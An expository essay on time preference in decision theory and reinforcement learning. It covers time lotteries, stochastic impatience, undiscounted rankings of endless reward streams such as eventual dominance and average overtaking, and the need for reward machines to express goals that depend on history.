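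DeJarnette and colleagues connect this preference with an attitude to uncertain dates. A time lottery pays a fixed prize at a random time, such as $100 in either 5 or 15 weeks with equal probability. The alternative is $100 in exactly 10 weeks. With a discount factor of 0.9 a week, the certain date is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of the prize and the random date is worth ½(0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁵) ≈ 0.40. An agent with a constant discount factor below 1 always prefers the random date, because receiving the prize five weeks early raises its value by more than receiving it five weeks late lowers it. With γ = 1, the two are equally good.

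*Time Lotteries* (2014), the working paper that preceded the published article, describes an experiment with 197 people at the Wharton Behavioral Lab. They made five choices between payment dates with the same average but different spreads, and one decision from the session determined their payment. The first choice was between $15 in 2 weeks and a lottery that paid $15 in 1 week with probability 0.75 and in 5 weeks with probability 0.25. Delays went up to 12 weeks in one group and 5 weeks in the other.

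| Result | Delays up to 12 weeks | Delays up to 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the certain date in the first question | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Choices of the less spread-out date, all questions | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| Always chose the more spread-out date | 2.9% | 9.9% |

Discounting predicts that people will always choose the more spread-out date, and DeJarnette and colleagues emphasize how few did. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, since about 3% of people would do so if they flipped a coin for each of the five questions. For short delays, choices split almost evenly, as they would if people were indifferent. The results for long delays are harder to explain with a constant discount factor, because longer delays should have made the spread-out dates more attractive.

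People who were more averse to ordinary money gambles also tended to be more averse to uncertain dates. Standard discounting does not explain this correlation, because the prize's value multiplies both options and cancels. Earlier surveys differ on how common aversion to uncertain dates is. DeJarnette and colleagues mention one of business owners in which only about a third preferred the certain date, and another in which most respondents did.

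### Why the two preferences conflict

DeJarnette and colleagues prove that in a broad class of models, an agent can't both want the better prize sooner (stochastic impatience) and dislike an uncertain date, though both preferences seem reasonable. In these models, an agent who even once chooses a certain date over a random one with the same average must violate stochastic impatience in some other choice.

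One of their models is enough to see why. Suppose a prize x on date t has utility φ(βᵗv(x)), where β is a discount factor below 1 and φ is an increasing function that adds a further attitude to risk. The logarithm of βᵗv(x) is

log v(x) − kt, with k = −log β,

so utility is some increasing function F of this difference. Delay now works like a fixed cost of k per period.

If F is concave, so that it rises more and more slowly, the person dislikes spread in log v(x) − kt, and a random date creates spread. So does giving the better prize the earlier date, because that pairing produces the best and worst of the four possible outcomes, while the opposite pairing produces the two in between, with the same average. A person with a concave F therefore prefers a certain date to a random one but wants the better prize later. If F is convex, both preferences reverse.

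Only a straight line avoids the conflict, because it makes the person indifferent in both cases. For example, the manager who satisfies the γ = 1 axiom and subtracts 1 for every wait dislikes waiting, but doesn't mind whether the wait is certain or random, or which prize it delays.

The impossibility depends on how discounting changes over time. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (Pan, 2022) proves that both preferences are possible if people become more impatient about dates further in the future. The loss from delay then grows faster and faster instead of by k each period. Even if F is convex, a rapidly growing loss can make a random date worse than a certain one. Pan cites several experiments that found this pattern of impatience, particularly over short delays, but the evidence is mixed. Someone with this pattern also violates stationarity, and with it temporal γ-indifference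 for any positive factor.

### Separating time from risk

In economists' standard model, the same function determines how much a person dislikes risky consumption and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Data on savings and asset prices seem easier to explain if people dislike risk much more than unevenness, so many economists use models that set the two attitudes independently.

Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, show how far time and risk preferences can be separated before stochastic impatience fails. They assume that people add up discounted utilities when there is no risk and maximize expected utility when there is. Utility must then be an increasing function φ of the discounted total. In the standard model, φ is a straight line. If φ curves too much in either direction, the person violates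 stochastic impatience.

One example is a choice between two lotteries over permanent raises in consumption. Option A gives equal chances of a 20% raise starting today and a 10% raise starting next year. Option B gives equal chances of a 10% raise starting today and a 20% raise starting next year. A person who satisfies stochastic impatience prefers A. But A includes both the best outcome and the worst one, so a sufficiently risk-averse person chooses B.

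In one influential model of asset prices, the coefficient of risk aversion is 10 and the coefficient of aversion to uneven consumption over time is about 0.67. People with these preferences choose B. The preferences belong to a family developed by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and Dillenberger and colleagues find that every application of that family they know of violates stochastic impatience. They suggest that economists who find the property appealing could explain some of the apparent risk aversion in other ways, such as mistaken beliefs about stock returns.

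The conflict disappears for an agent that doesn't discount, as long as each raise lasts equally long whenever it starts. Moving a raise then doesn't change any total, so the agent is indifferent between the two pairings however much φ curves. The agent can have any degree of risk aversion without violating stochastic impatience, although it violates the γ = 1 axiom unless φ is a straight line.

According to *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026), standard models can't in general separate attitudes to time and risk while also being time consistent and indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved. The manager who ranks whole histories by √x has all three properties, but only by remembering the total so far, which the undiscounted exponential manager doesn't need to do.

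### Six plans for one grid

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) give reinforcement learning agents the memory they need to have separate attitudes to time and risk. They let an agent's policy depend on the date and on a running total of past rewards. For tasks of a known length, their method can combine any non-increasing discount function with a range of attitudes to risk.

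They illustrate the choice with an agent that crosses a grid toward one of six targets. The nearest takes two moves to reach and the farthest twelve. From nearest to farthest, the targets give a reward of 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, a certain 20, 70 or 20, and 40 or 30. Where there are two possible amounts, they are equally likely. The risk-averse agents use exponential utility, 1 − exp(−βx), where x is now the discounted reward and a larger β means more risk aversion.

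The table gives the best target for each agent. Moghimi and colleagues report the first two columns of results, and the last column follows from the same formula without discounting.

| Attitude to risk | γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | Second | First | Fifth |
| β = 0.5 | Third | Fifth | Sixth |
| β = 1.5 | Fourth | Sixth | Sixth |

With discounting, all six plans are different. Replacing γ = 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose a farther one, because hyperbolic discounting discounts more heavily at first and less heavily later. The effect of a discount function therefore depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

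The three agents in the last column are all indifferent to pure delay, but only the risk-neutral agent satisfies the γ = 1 axiom. That agent goes to the fifth target, which has the highest average payoff, at 45. The other two go to the sixth, where the average is 35 but the worst outcome is 30, compared with 20 at the fifth.

Discounting also weakens risk aversion as time passes. After n steps, an agent with exponential utility multiplies its remaining rewards by γⁿ, which has the same effect as reducing its risk aversion from β to βγⁿ. With γ = 0.9, only about 12% of the original risk aversion is left after 20 steps. Moghimi and colleagues use this to approximate tasks that never end. Their agent follows its own attitudes to time and risk up to some date, then switches to a risk-neutral policy with a constant discount factor. They prove a limit on how much worse the agent can do by switching.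 Without discounting, β stays the same at every step, so the agent never reaches a date after which it can ignore risk.

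## What happens when histories never end?

The γ = 1 axiom covers only finite histories, and it compares histories of different lengths, since t·h is one step longer than h. An agent that never stops has to choose between policies whose histories go on forever. Bowling and colleagues compare such policies after equal numbers of steps, and under that comparison, even an undiscounted agent can care about delay.

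### Comparing policies at equal lengths

Under their rule, eventual dominance, an agent weakly prefers policy π₁ to policy π₂ if there is some N such that, for every n ≥ N, it weakly prefers π₁'s lottery over n-step histories to π₂'s. For an agent that adds up undiscounted rewards, this means π₁'s expected total must be at least as high as π₂'s at every step from N on.

Suppose one policy has the office robot fetch a coffee on every step, for rewards of 1, 1, 1, …, and another has it wait one step before doing the same, for rewards of 0, 1, 1, 1, …. After n steps the totals are n and n − 1, so the agent strictly prefers the first policy, even though γ = 1 and the wait itself has zero reward.

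Adding a wait to the front of a finite history makes it longer but removes nothing from it. When we compare two endless streams over their first n steps, the wait pushes one reward past the cutoff. If xₙ is the reward on step n of the original stream, the delayed stream's total is lower by exactly xₙ. For ten coffees followed by endless waits, xₙ is zero after step 10, so the two totals are equal from then on. If the coffees never stop, the delayed total is lower by 1 at every cutoff.

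Suppose a fair coin decides which of two endless reward streams, x or y, an agent receives, and the agent must choose one of them to delay by a step. After n steps, the expected total reward is ½(xₙ − yₙ) higher if the agent delays y rather than x, where xₙ and yₙ are the streams' original rewards at step n. If x earns 2 on every step and y earns 1, this margin is always ½, so the agent prefers to delay y. But if x differs from y only by a bonus of 100 on the first step, the margin is zero from step 2 on, and the agent is indifferent about which to delay even though it much prefers x to y.

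Discounting gives the same margin for the streams of 2s and 1s. The advantage of delaying the worse history was ½(1 − γ) times the gap in utility. Here the utilities are 2/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so the gap is 1/(1 − γ) and the advantage is ½ for every γ below 1. Making this agent more patient doesn't bring it closer to indifference, because the gap grows in proportion as 1 − γ shrinks.

### Policies that eventual dominance can't rank

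Completeness requires the agent to rank every pair of lotteries over finite histories, but this doesn't guarantee that it can rank every pair of policies. Suppose two policies produce coffees in these patterns, which repeat every four steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second policy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
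| Difference in totals | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two policies keep overtaking each other, so neither is eventually at least as good as the other. The agent isn't indifferent between them either, because indifference requires weakly preferring each to the other. The result about the reward hypothesis still holds despite such unranked pairs, because Bowling and colleagues apply the same rule to the goal and to the reward, so a reward that fits the goal leaves the same pairs of policies unranked.

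A constant discount factor below 1 removes most of the gaps. If rewards are bounded, the discounted totals converge, and the policy with the higher limit eventually stays ahead. Gaps can remain only when the limits are exactly equal. With γ = 0.9, the streams 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 9/19, 0, 1, 0, 1, … have the same discounted total, but the lead changes at every step.

### What average reward and bias settle

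Agents that run indefinitely are often designed to maximize average reward, the limit of the total after n steps divided by n. Under this objective, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, … are equally good, since both average 1. Rewards in any finite number of steps don't affect the average, however large they are.

Bowling and colleagues prove two propositions that connect average reward to eventual dominance when γ = 1. If both policies have an average reward, the one with the higher average is eventually ahead. If the averages are equal and both policies have a bias, the one with the higher bias is eventually ahead. A policy's bias is the limit of its total reward after n steps minus n times its average reward. The constant stream of coffees has a bias of 0 and the delayed one has a bias of −1, so by the second proposition the constant stream is eventually ahead.

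Neither proposition applies when the limits don't exist. In the table above, both policies average ½, but the first policy's total minus n/2 cycles through ½, 0, −½ and 0, so it has no bias. Some streams don't even have an average, such as one coffee, then two waits, four coffees, eight waits and so on. If a second stream swaps the coffees and waits, the first stream's total minus the second's is 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on at the ends of the blocks. The lead alternates between the two streams and keeps growing.

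In the remaining case, the streams tie on both average and bias. For example, ½, ¼, ⅛, … and 0, ½, ¼, … both average 0 and have a bias of 1. Under eventual dominance, the first is strictly better because its running total is ahead at every step, though by less and less. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) defines the overtaking criterion so that one stream is at least as good as another if any shortfall in its running total shrinks to zero, which makes these two equally good. Whether an undiscounted agent minds this delay therefore depends on which of these two very similar rules it uses.

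### A prize that is always worth waiting for

Suppose the robot can collect a prize once, on any step, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/n on step n. Nothing else has value. With γ = 1, collecting on step 2 gives 0.5, collecting on step 100 gives 0.99, and collecting one step later is always better. Randomizing doesn't help, because any random plan has an expected value below 1 and some fixed step gives more. So no policy is optimal. Waiting forever gives 0, which is worse than collecting on any step after the first.

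With γ = 0.9 and the first step undiscounted, collecting on step n is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹(1 − 1/n). That is 0.45 on step 2, 0.54 on step 3, about 0.547 on step 4 and 0.525 on step 5, so step 4 is best. Waiting from step n to step n + 1 increases the value exactly when γ > 1 − 1/n². At γ = 0.999 the best step is 32, and as γ approaches 1 the best step gets later without limit. The value of the best plan approaches 1, even though the plans approach waiting forever, which is worth 0.

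This can happen even when the agent's preferences are ordinary. Suppose a coffee is worth 1, and a machine that works only once produces a coffee with probability 1 − 1/n if the robot presses the button on step n. The robot can satisfy all five axioms and still have no best policy. But the environment needs infinitely many states, because the machine has to keep count of the steps.

The robot's preferences don't change over time either. If it plans to collect on step 100, it will want to wait until step 101 when step 100 arrives, but it already preferred step 101 at the start. Time consistency doesn't help the robot choose a plan when every available plan is worse than some other plan.

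The philosopher John Pollock posed a similar problem in 1983. He asked when we should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces his question.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe Donald, who is in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. After each day in Hell, he gets the same offer, with the two new days added to those he is already owed. If a day in Heaven is worth 1 and a day in Hell −1, accepting k offers and then stopping is worth k, so Donald accepts every offer and spends eternity in Hell. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, he would do best to accept two offers and stop.

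According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald's mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Waiting for a better prize makes sense only for an agent that will eventually collect it. They also argue that when no option is best, there is no single answer to what an agent should do. If the possible values have an upper limit, as they do for the prize, an agent can at least get close to that limit by choosing a late step; for example, collecting on step 1,000 gives 0.999.

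Keeping to such a plan may require the ability to bind oneself. In another of their cases, Eve may eat as many pieces of an infinitely divided apple as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more is better. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself and is sure that no choice influences later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. They think she loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

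### The indefinitely postponed splurge

Koopmans found the same pattern in a model of national saving. A planner divides output between consumption and investment, and can splurge by running down accumulated capital. If the population grows at a constant rate and the planner counts everyone's utility equally, a later splurge reaches more people. Shiell (2005) explains in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* that it is then always better to postpone the splurge, and in the limit the economy saves everything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

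Zero discounting alone doesn't cause the paradox in this model. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans found that zero is the lowest discount rate on utility per head for which an optimal path exists. Counting everyone equally in a population that grows by 3% a year multiplies the weight on utility per head by about 1.03 each year, like a discount factor above 1. Koopmans therefore put the minimum discount rate in that case at 3% in his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975).

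Cutting the problem off after a century doesn't help much. The best plan then concentrates consumption toward the end and runs capital down to whatever level the planner has to leave. Similarly, if the robot's task is known to last exactly 100 steps, the robot collects the prize on step 100. Each horizon has its own best plan, and a planner with no horizon can't follow them all.

The undiscounted model without population weights has an optimum, although total utility is usually infinite. Frank Ramsey, who rejected discounting on ethical grounds, avoided the infinite totals in 1928 by adding up how far each period's utility falls short of the highest attainable level. Koopmans later measured the shortfall from the highest level that the economy can sustain. The bias of a policy is defined similarly, by subtracting the long-run average from every reward. Some paths still can't be ranked this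 way, but Shiell reports that in Koopmans's model they are all infinitely worse than the ones that can, so the gaps don't affect which path is best.

Koopmans didn't think ethics alone could settle the discount rate. He first wanted to see what an objective would recommend, given the available technology and resources. In the model with a constant population, making distant generations richer would require large sacrifices now, so a positive rate leaves them permanently poorer than they could have been, an outcome he called "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

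### Why continuity leads to impatience

The continuity axiom in expected utility theory is about changes in probability. Economists who study endless streams often add a separate continuity condition about changes in the distant future. Suppose two streams count as close if they agree over a long initial stretch. The added condition requires that if a series of streams, each at least as good as some stream z, gets closer and closer to a stream x, then x is also at least as good as z.

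Continuity conflicts with γ = 1. If the robot fetches a single coffee on step n and waits on all other steps, then without discounting this is as good as a coffee on step 1, whatever n is. But the stream is identical to waiting forever for the first n − 1 steps, and that stretch gets longer as n grows. By continuity, waiting forever must be at least as good as a coffee on step 1, which can't be true if the robot values coffee. A constant discount factor below 1 avoids the conflict because the value of the coffee, γⁿ⁻¹, shrinks to zero as n grows.

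Koopmans's 1960 result about impatience relied on a continuity condition. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that a complete and suitably continuous ranking can't both treat all steps alike and respond to an improvement on any one of them. Whether a ranking is continuous depends on which streams count as close. Jonsson uses a distance that adds up the differences between two streams over all steps and caps the total at 1. On that measure, a stream with one coffee on step n is at distance 1 from a stream with none, however large n is, so the argument for impatience fails.

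Pitis requires discounting in the long run through a condition called horizon continuity. Let ΠₙΩ be the policy that follows Π for n steps and then switches to Ω. As n grows, the utility of ΠₙΩ must approach the utility of Π. In the prize problem, let Π wait forever and let Ω collect at once. With γ = 1, collecting after n steps is worth 1 − 1/(n + 1), which approaches 1, while waiting forever is worth 0, so the agent violates the condition. With γ = 0.9, the value of collecting after n steps approaches 0, the value of waiting forever.

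Pitis uses horizon continuity to prove that if some policy is optimal, there is an optimal policy whose choices depend only on the current state. The proof takes the optimal policy's rule for the first step and repeats it for one more step at a time. The policy remains optimal after each repetition, and horizon continuity ensures that it is still optimal when the rule is repeated forever. Without horizon continuity, that last step can fail. If the prize is always worth 1 and γ = 1, waiting any finite number of steps before collecting it is optimal, but waiting forever earns nothing.

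Standard objectives satisfy horizon continuity when rewards are bounded and γ is a constant below 1, or when γ = 1 and the task ends.

Meyer and Epstein ruled out factors above 1 by assuming that the utilities of all endless streams stay within some bound. The same assumption also restricts when γ can equal 1. If a coffee has a reward of 1 and a factor of 1, putting k coffees in front of a stream adds k to its value, so enough coffees would push the value past any bound. An agent with bounded utility can therefore have γ(t) = 1 only if the transition t is a pure delay, and if it satisfies the γ = 1 axiom for every transition, it must be indifferent to everything. Pitis's reply, that an agent needs no opinion about streams it could never face, can also help here if the environment limits the number of coffees. Bowling and colleagues can't give that reply, because their agents rank all finite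 histories, including impossible ones, but they avoid the problem by not assuming a bound.

### No complete ranking that anyone can write down

Suppose we drop continuity and require only that raising one reward and lowering none makes a stream better, and that swapping two rewards makes no difference. Eventual dominance with γ = 1 meets both requirements but leaves some pairs of streams unranked. In 2003, the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical utility function on endless streams satisfies both requirements, even if every reward is 0 or 1.

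Their proof starts by listing the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number a between 0 and 1, let x(a) be the stream that has a 1 on step n if qₙ < a and a 0 otherwise, and let y(a) be the same stream with one of its 0s changed to a 1. Since y(a) is better than x(a), there is a gap between their utilities. Now take a larger number b. The stream x(b) has infinitely many 1s that x(a) lacks, so it is better than y(a), after swapping two rewards in y(a) if necessary. The gap for b therefore lies entirely above the gap for a. Every real number between 0 and 1 then has its own gap, and each gap contains a different rational number. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational ones.

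An agent could still have a complete ranking that no utility function represents. Shiell mentions proofs by Svensson and by Fleurbaey and Michel that such rankings exist, but the proofs rely on the axiom of choice and similar tools, which don't provide a ranking anyone could use. According to Jonsson, Luc Lauwers proved in 2010 that no explicit definition can meet both requirements and compare every pair of streams made of 0s and 1s.

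William Zame had come to a similar conclusion in 2007. He also showed that if swapping finitely many rewards never matters, the agent has no strict preference between almost any two streams, in a precise sense of "almost any". Eventual dominance is an example. If separate fair coins determine each reward in two streams, the difference between their totals is a random walk, which with probability 1 keeps crossing zero, so neither stream stays ahead. Gaps like the one in the table about coffee are therefore typical of streams chosen at random.

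### What a delay costs when the task never ends

Agents with finitely many states and actions produce much more regular streams if they follow stationary policies, meaning they choose actions based only on the current state. Their expected rewards consist of a repeating pattern plus a part with a finite total. Jonsson shows that a few plausible axioms determine a complete undiscounted ranking of these streams.

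One of his examples, adapted from a 1968 paper by Denardo and Miller, is a case that such a ranking has to decide. An agent can choose the stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … or take a reward of c first and then receive the same stream one step late. The first option's running total minus the second's alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing, so neither option overtakes the other for good.

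The average overtaking criterion takes the long-run average of these differences. Here that average is 1 − c, so the agent should take the delay if c is more than 1, refuse it if c is less than 1, and be indifferent if c equals 1. The differences between the two coffee patterns in the table average zero, so the agent is indifferent between them. In problems with finitely many states and actions, average overtaking selects the same policies as comparing discounted totals and letting the discount factor approach 1.

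Jonsson starts from five axioms for an incomplete ranking of bounded reward streams:

- Improving a stream on some step, and worsening it on none, makes it better.
- Swapping two rewards makes no difference.
- If one stream is better than another whenever both stop after n steps, for every n from some point on, then it is at least as good overall.
- Putting the same first reward in front of two streams leaves their ranking unchanged, which is Koopmans's stationarity.
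- Adding the same stream of rewards to both leaves their ranking unchanged.

If a stationary policy is the best one under any ranking that satisfies these axioms, it is also the best stationary policy under average overtaking. To get the whole ranking, Jonsson also requires it to be complete for streams from stationary policies and continuous in a sense that covers small changes to the first reward. Any ranking that satisfies all seven conditions agrees with average overtaking on these streams, so a best stationary policy always exists.

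The proof shows that the agent's preferences about delaying streams determine how it ranks streams in general. Let σ be the stream whose value at each step is the total of u so far minus the total of v so far. If we delay σ by one step and subtract the result from σ, we get u − v. By the last of the five axioms, the agent therefore prefers u to v exactly when it prefers σ to the delayed copy.

Jonsson's alternative set of axioms specifies how much reward offsets a delay. The compensation principle, which he takes from earlier work with Mark Voorneveld, requires the agent to be indifferent between a stream and the same stream delayed by one step if the delayed stream starts with a reward equal to the original's long-run average. Together with the first and last of the five axioms, this principle also gives the average overtaking ranking for streams from stationary policies.

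A pure delay therefore makes an endless stream worse by the stream's average reward. If a fair coin decides between two such streams, the agent prefers to delay the one with the lower average, and it is indifferent only if the averages are equal. The indifference that the γ = 1 axiom requires for all finite histories still holds for streams that eventually stop producing rewards, because their averages are all zero. It also holds for any two streams with the same average, even if one is much better because of its early rewards.

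These theorems don't cover the prize problem because its environment needs infinitely many states. Average overtaking doesn't solve it, since collecting one step later gives a higher total at every step from then on.

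## Which goals violate the axiom, and does adding memory repair them?

Many goals that people might give a robot violate the γ = 1 axiom even when every history is short. Some, such as fetching coffee at least once, still satisfy the general axiom with a discount factor that varies from step to step. Others, such as fetching coffee after someone asks for it, don't satisfy it with any discount factor. A designer can repair these by adding a record of the past to each transition, but then it becomes less clear what the axiom rules out.

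### At least once

Suppose someone only wants the robot to fetch at least one coffee. A history is worth 1 if it contains f and 0 if it doesn't. A fair coin decides between f and the empty history ε, and the extra step is another coffee. If the extra coffee goes before f, the mixture is ½ ff + ½ ε, which is worth ½. If it goes before ε, the robot fetches exactly one coffee either way, which is worth 1. The γ = 1 axiom requires indifference between these two mixtures, so this goal violates it.

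The general axiom allows the goal, which can be represented with r(f) = 1, γ(f) = 0, and a reward of 0 and a factor of 1 for every other step. Nothing after the first coffee can change the value of the history, so the factor for that coffee is zero. "Never spill" works the same way, with r(s) = −1 and γ(s) = 0. Setting the factor to zero works only if the person has no other concerns. As the first section showed, it fails for the employer who also minds spills.

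### One thing after another

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) has an example that suits the office robot, in which a coffee earns a reward only if someone has asked for one and not yet received it. Let q be a request, and let each coffee that answers a request be worth 1. Then f alone is worth 0, the same as the empty history, but qf is worth 1 and q is worth 0. Temporal γ-indifference requires

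u(qf) − u(q) = γ(q)[u(f) − u(ε)],

which comes to 1 = γ(q) × 0. No discount factor satisfies this. Any goal of the form "do A, then B" fails in the same way if neither step is worth anything without the other.

Giving B some value of its own doesn't necessarily help. If an unrequested coffee is worth ½ and a requested one is worth 1, γ(q) must be at least 2, above the limit Bowling and colleagues set.

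*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a longer example, in which a mining agent must find equipment, then collect ore, then take it to a marketplace. Delivering gold earns 1 and delivering platinum earns 1.1, but the agent gets nothing if it does the steps out of order. The reward for visiting the marketplace therefore depends on several earlier steps.

### Where the agent ends up

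In chess, it doesn't matter how a player reaches checkmate. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe goals of this kind with an axiom they call path-obliviousness. Each transition in their setup records the states before and after an action, and a history must be a connected route through states. The axiom says that a comparison between two mixtures must stay the same when we replace the routes in one part of each mixture with others that have the same distribution of final states. The new routes may start from a different state, as long as they all start from the same one. Two routes with the same start and end are therefore equally good.

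Path-obliviousness is stronger than additivity, so these goals satisfy the γ = 1 axiom on connected routes. If the agent can reach every state from some state s₀, the utility of a route from s to s′ has the form

u = φ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ assigns a number to each state. To construct φ, set φ(s₀) = 0 and let φ(s) be the utility of any route from s₀ to s. It doesn't matter which route we pick, because they are all equally good. Going from s₀ to s and then on to s′ is worth φ(s′) in total, so the second part must be worth φ(s′) − φ(s).

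Whether such a goal satisfies the axiom depends on what information the transitions include. Suppose the employer wants the robot to be in the mailroom at the end of the day. Let m be a step that ends in the mailroom and o a step that ends anywhere else. Then u(m) = 1 and u(o) = 0, so a Markov reward would make mo worth 1 + γ(m) × 0 = 1. But mo should be worth 0 because the robot ends outside the mailroom, so no discount factor works. If each transition also includes where the robot was before the step, the designer can give a reward of 1 for entering the mailroom and −1 for leaving it, and γ = 1 works.

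Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh include freestyle swimming among their examples but exclude gymnastics, where the whole performance counts. Swimming qualifies only if the state includes the elapsed time, which is already a small record of the past.

### Two good policies that make two bad ones good

The first section's result about acceptable and unacceptable policies comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). One of the paper's counterexamples has two states, each with the same two actions, x and y. The acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. If both policies are optimal, then x and y are both optimal in each state. A policy that chooses x in both states is then optimal too, although the designer wanted to exclude it.

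*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule. A set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward only if it consists of every policy that picks from a fixed set of allowed actions in each state. "Always go in the same direction" breaks this rule because going east is allowed in every square of a grid, and so is going north, but mixing them isn't. A single deterministic policy is much easier to express. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the designer can reward each action that matches the policy with 1 and every other action with −1.

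Abel and colleagues also showed that for some tasks, no choice of discount factor helps. Failures also occur outside contrived cases. When the researchers sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, they found some sets that no reward could express in nearly every setting. Rewards could express fewer sets when the policies within a set differed more.

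Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state example to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. Write x₁ and y₁ for the actions in the first state and x₂ and y₂ for those in the second. The designer wants x₁y₂ and y₁x₂ to be better than x₁x₂ and y₁y₂. Bowling and colleagues consider only the first step x₁ and state that no γ(x₁) satisfies the axiom. That step alone isn't enough for a contradiction, since an agent that prefers y₂ to x₂ could have a positive γ(x₁) and prefer x₁y₂ to x₁x₂. We also need the other first step. The two preferences require

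γ(x₁)[u(y₂) − u(x₂)] > 0 and γ(y₁)[u(x₂) − u(y₂)] > 0,

and these can't both be true when the discount factors are at least zero. So the diagnosis is right, but the printed argument is incomplete.

A second counterexample by Abel and colleagues fails for a different reason. Its acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches, so they produce identical histories. No preference over histories can separate them, whether or not the fifth axiom holds.

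### A cliff that defeats every constant discount

The cliff walker described earlier values staying forever on the low, middle and high paths at 100, 0 and 50. To see why no constant discount factor fits, we need the values that Pitis gives to four routes that end on the low path:

| Starting path | Jump down right away | Walk one step first |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80 | 70 |
| High (two jumps in a row) | 70 | 60 |

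With a constant γ, the reward for each step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, because that reward plus γ times 80 has to equal 70. The reward for each step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ) per step, so for any γ below 1, staying on the middle path forever comes out exactly 10 better than staying on the high path, when it is supposed to be 50 worse. With γ = 1, both rewards are −10 and the two paths tie.

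The values fit if the discount factor depends on the action. Pitis uses a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 for staying on the high path, a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 for staying on the middle one, and a factor of 0.9 for everything else. Since these factors are all between 0 and 1, the agent satisfies temporal γ-indifference without any record of its past.

### Combining goals

Two goals can each satisfy the general axiom and still violate it when combined. Suppose someone wants the robot to fetch coffee at least once and deliver the mail at least once, with each worth 1. The coffee goal needs γ(f) = 0 because a second coffee is worth nothing, and the mail goal needs γ(f) = 1 because a mail delivery is still worth 1 after a coffee. No single γ(f) works for both. The goals of the employer who wants one coffee and no spills conflict in the same way.

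Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves a general version. The individual goals and their combination must all satisfy expected utility theory and dynamic consistency. In addition, if two options are equally good according to every individual goal, they must be equally good according to the combination. A theorem by John Harsanyi then makes the combined value a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant. When a step t comes first, goal i multiplies what follows by γᵢ(t) and the combination multiplies it by γ(t). Matching the terms for each goal gives

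wᵢγᵢ(t) = wᵢγ(t),

where wᵢ is the goal's weight. If no weight is zero, every γᵢ(t) must equal γ(t). Goals with different discount factors therefore have no Markov combination.

Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between work and play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

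| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the agent forgets that it has played, it faces the same choice at the next step and plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

A designer can combine goals that all have γ = 1 by multiplying each goal's rewards by its weight and adding the results. The combined goal is again a plain sum of rewards. Goals that all have γ = 0.9 combine just as easily, so the advantage comes from sharing a discount factor, not from setting it to 1. Pitis asks whether there is an objective time preference that every goal should share, which would remove the conflict, but leaves the question open.

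### Adding a record to each transition

When a goal fits no discount factor, the value of a step depends on something earlier that the transition doesn't record. The obvious repair is to record it, for example with a reward machine, which has finitely many internal states, processes a history step by step, and outputs rewards. For coffee on request, the machine needs two states, "no request waiting" and "request waiting". A request moves it to the second state. A coffee in that state gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine back to the first state, where a coffee gives no reward.

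Attaching the machine's state to each transition makes a coffee with a request waiting and a coffee without one different transitions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The value of a history is then the sum of these rewards, with γ = 1. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) adds the machine's state to each observation to make the same repair for agents that see only part of their surroundings.

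The agent can sometimes learn the machine instead of getting it from a designer. The algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* collect histories, use a standard method to infer a machine that explains the rewards, and add the machine's state to what the agent observes. Without that state the agent will perform poorly, because whether a coffee earns a reward will seem random.

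The table shows what each goal needs. In the third column, the discount factor can depend on the transition but must stay between 0 and 1, inclusive.

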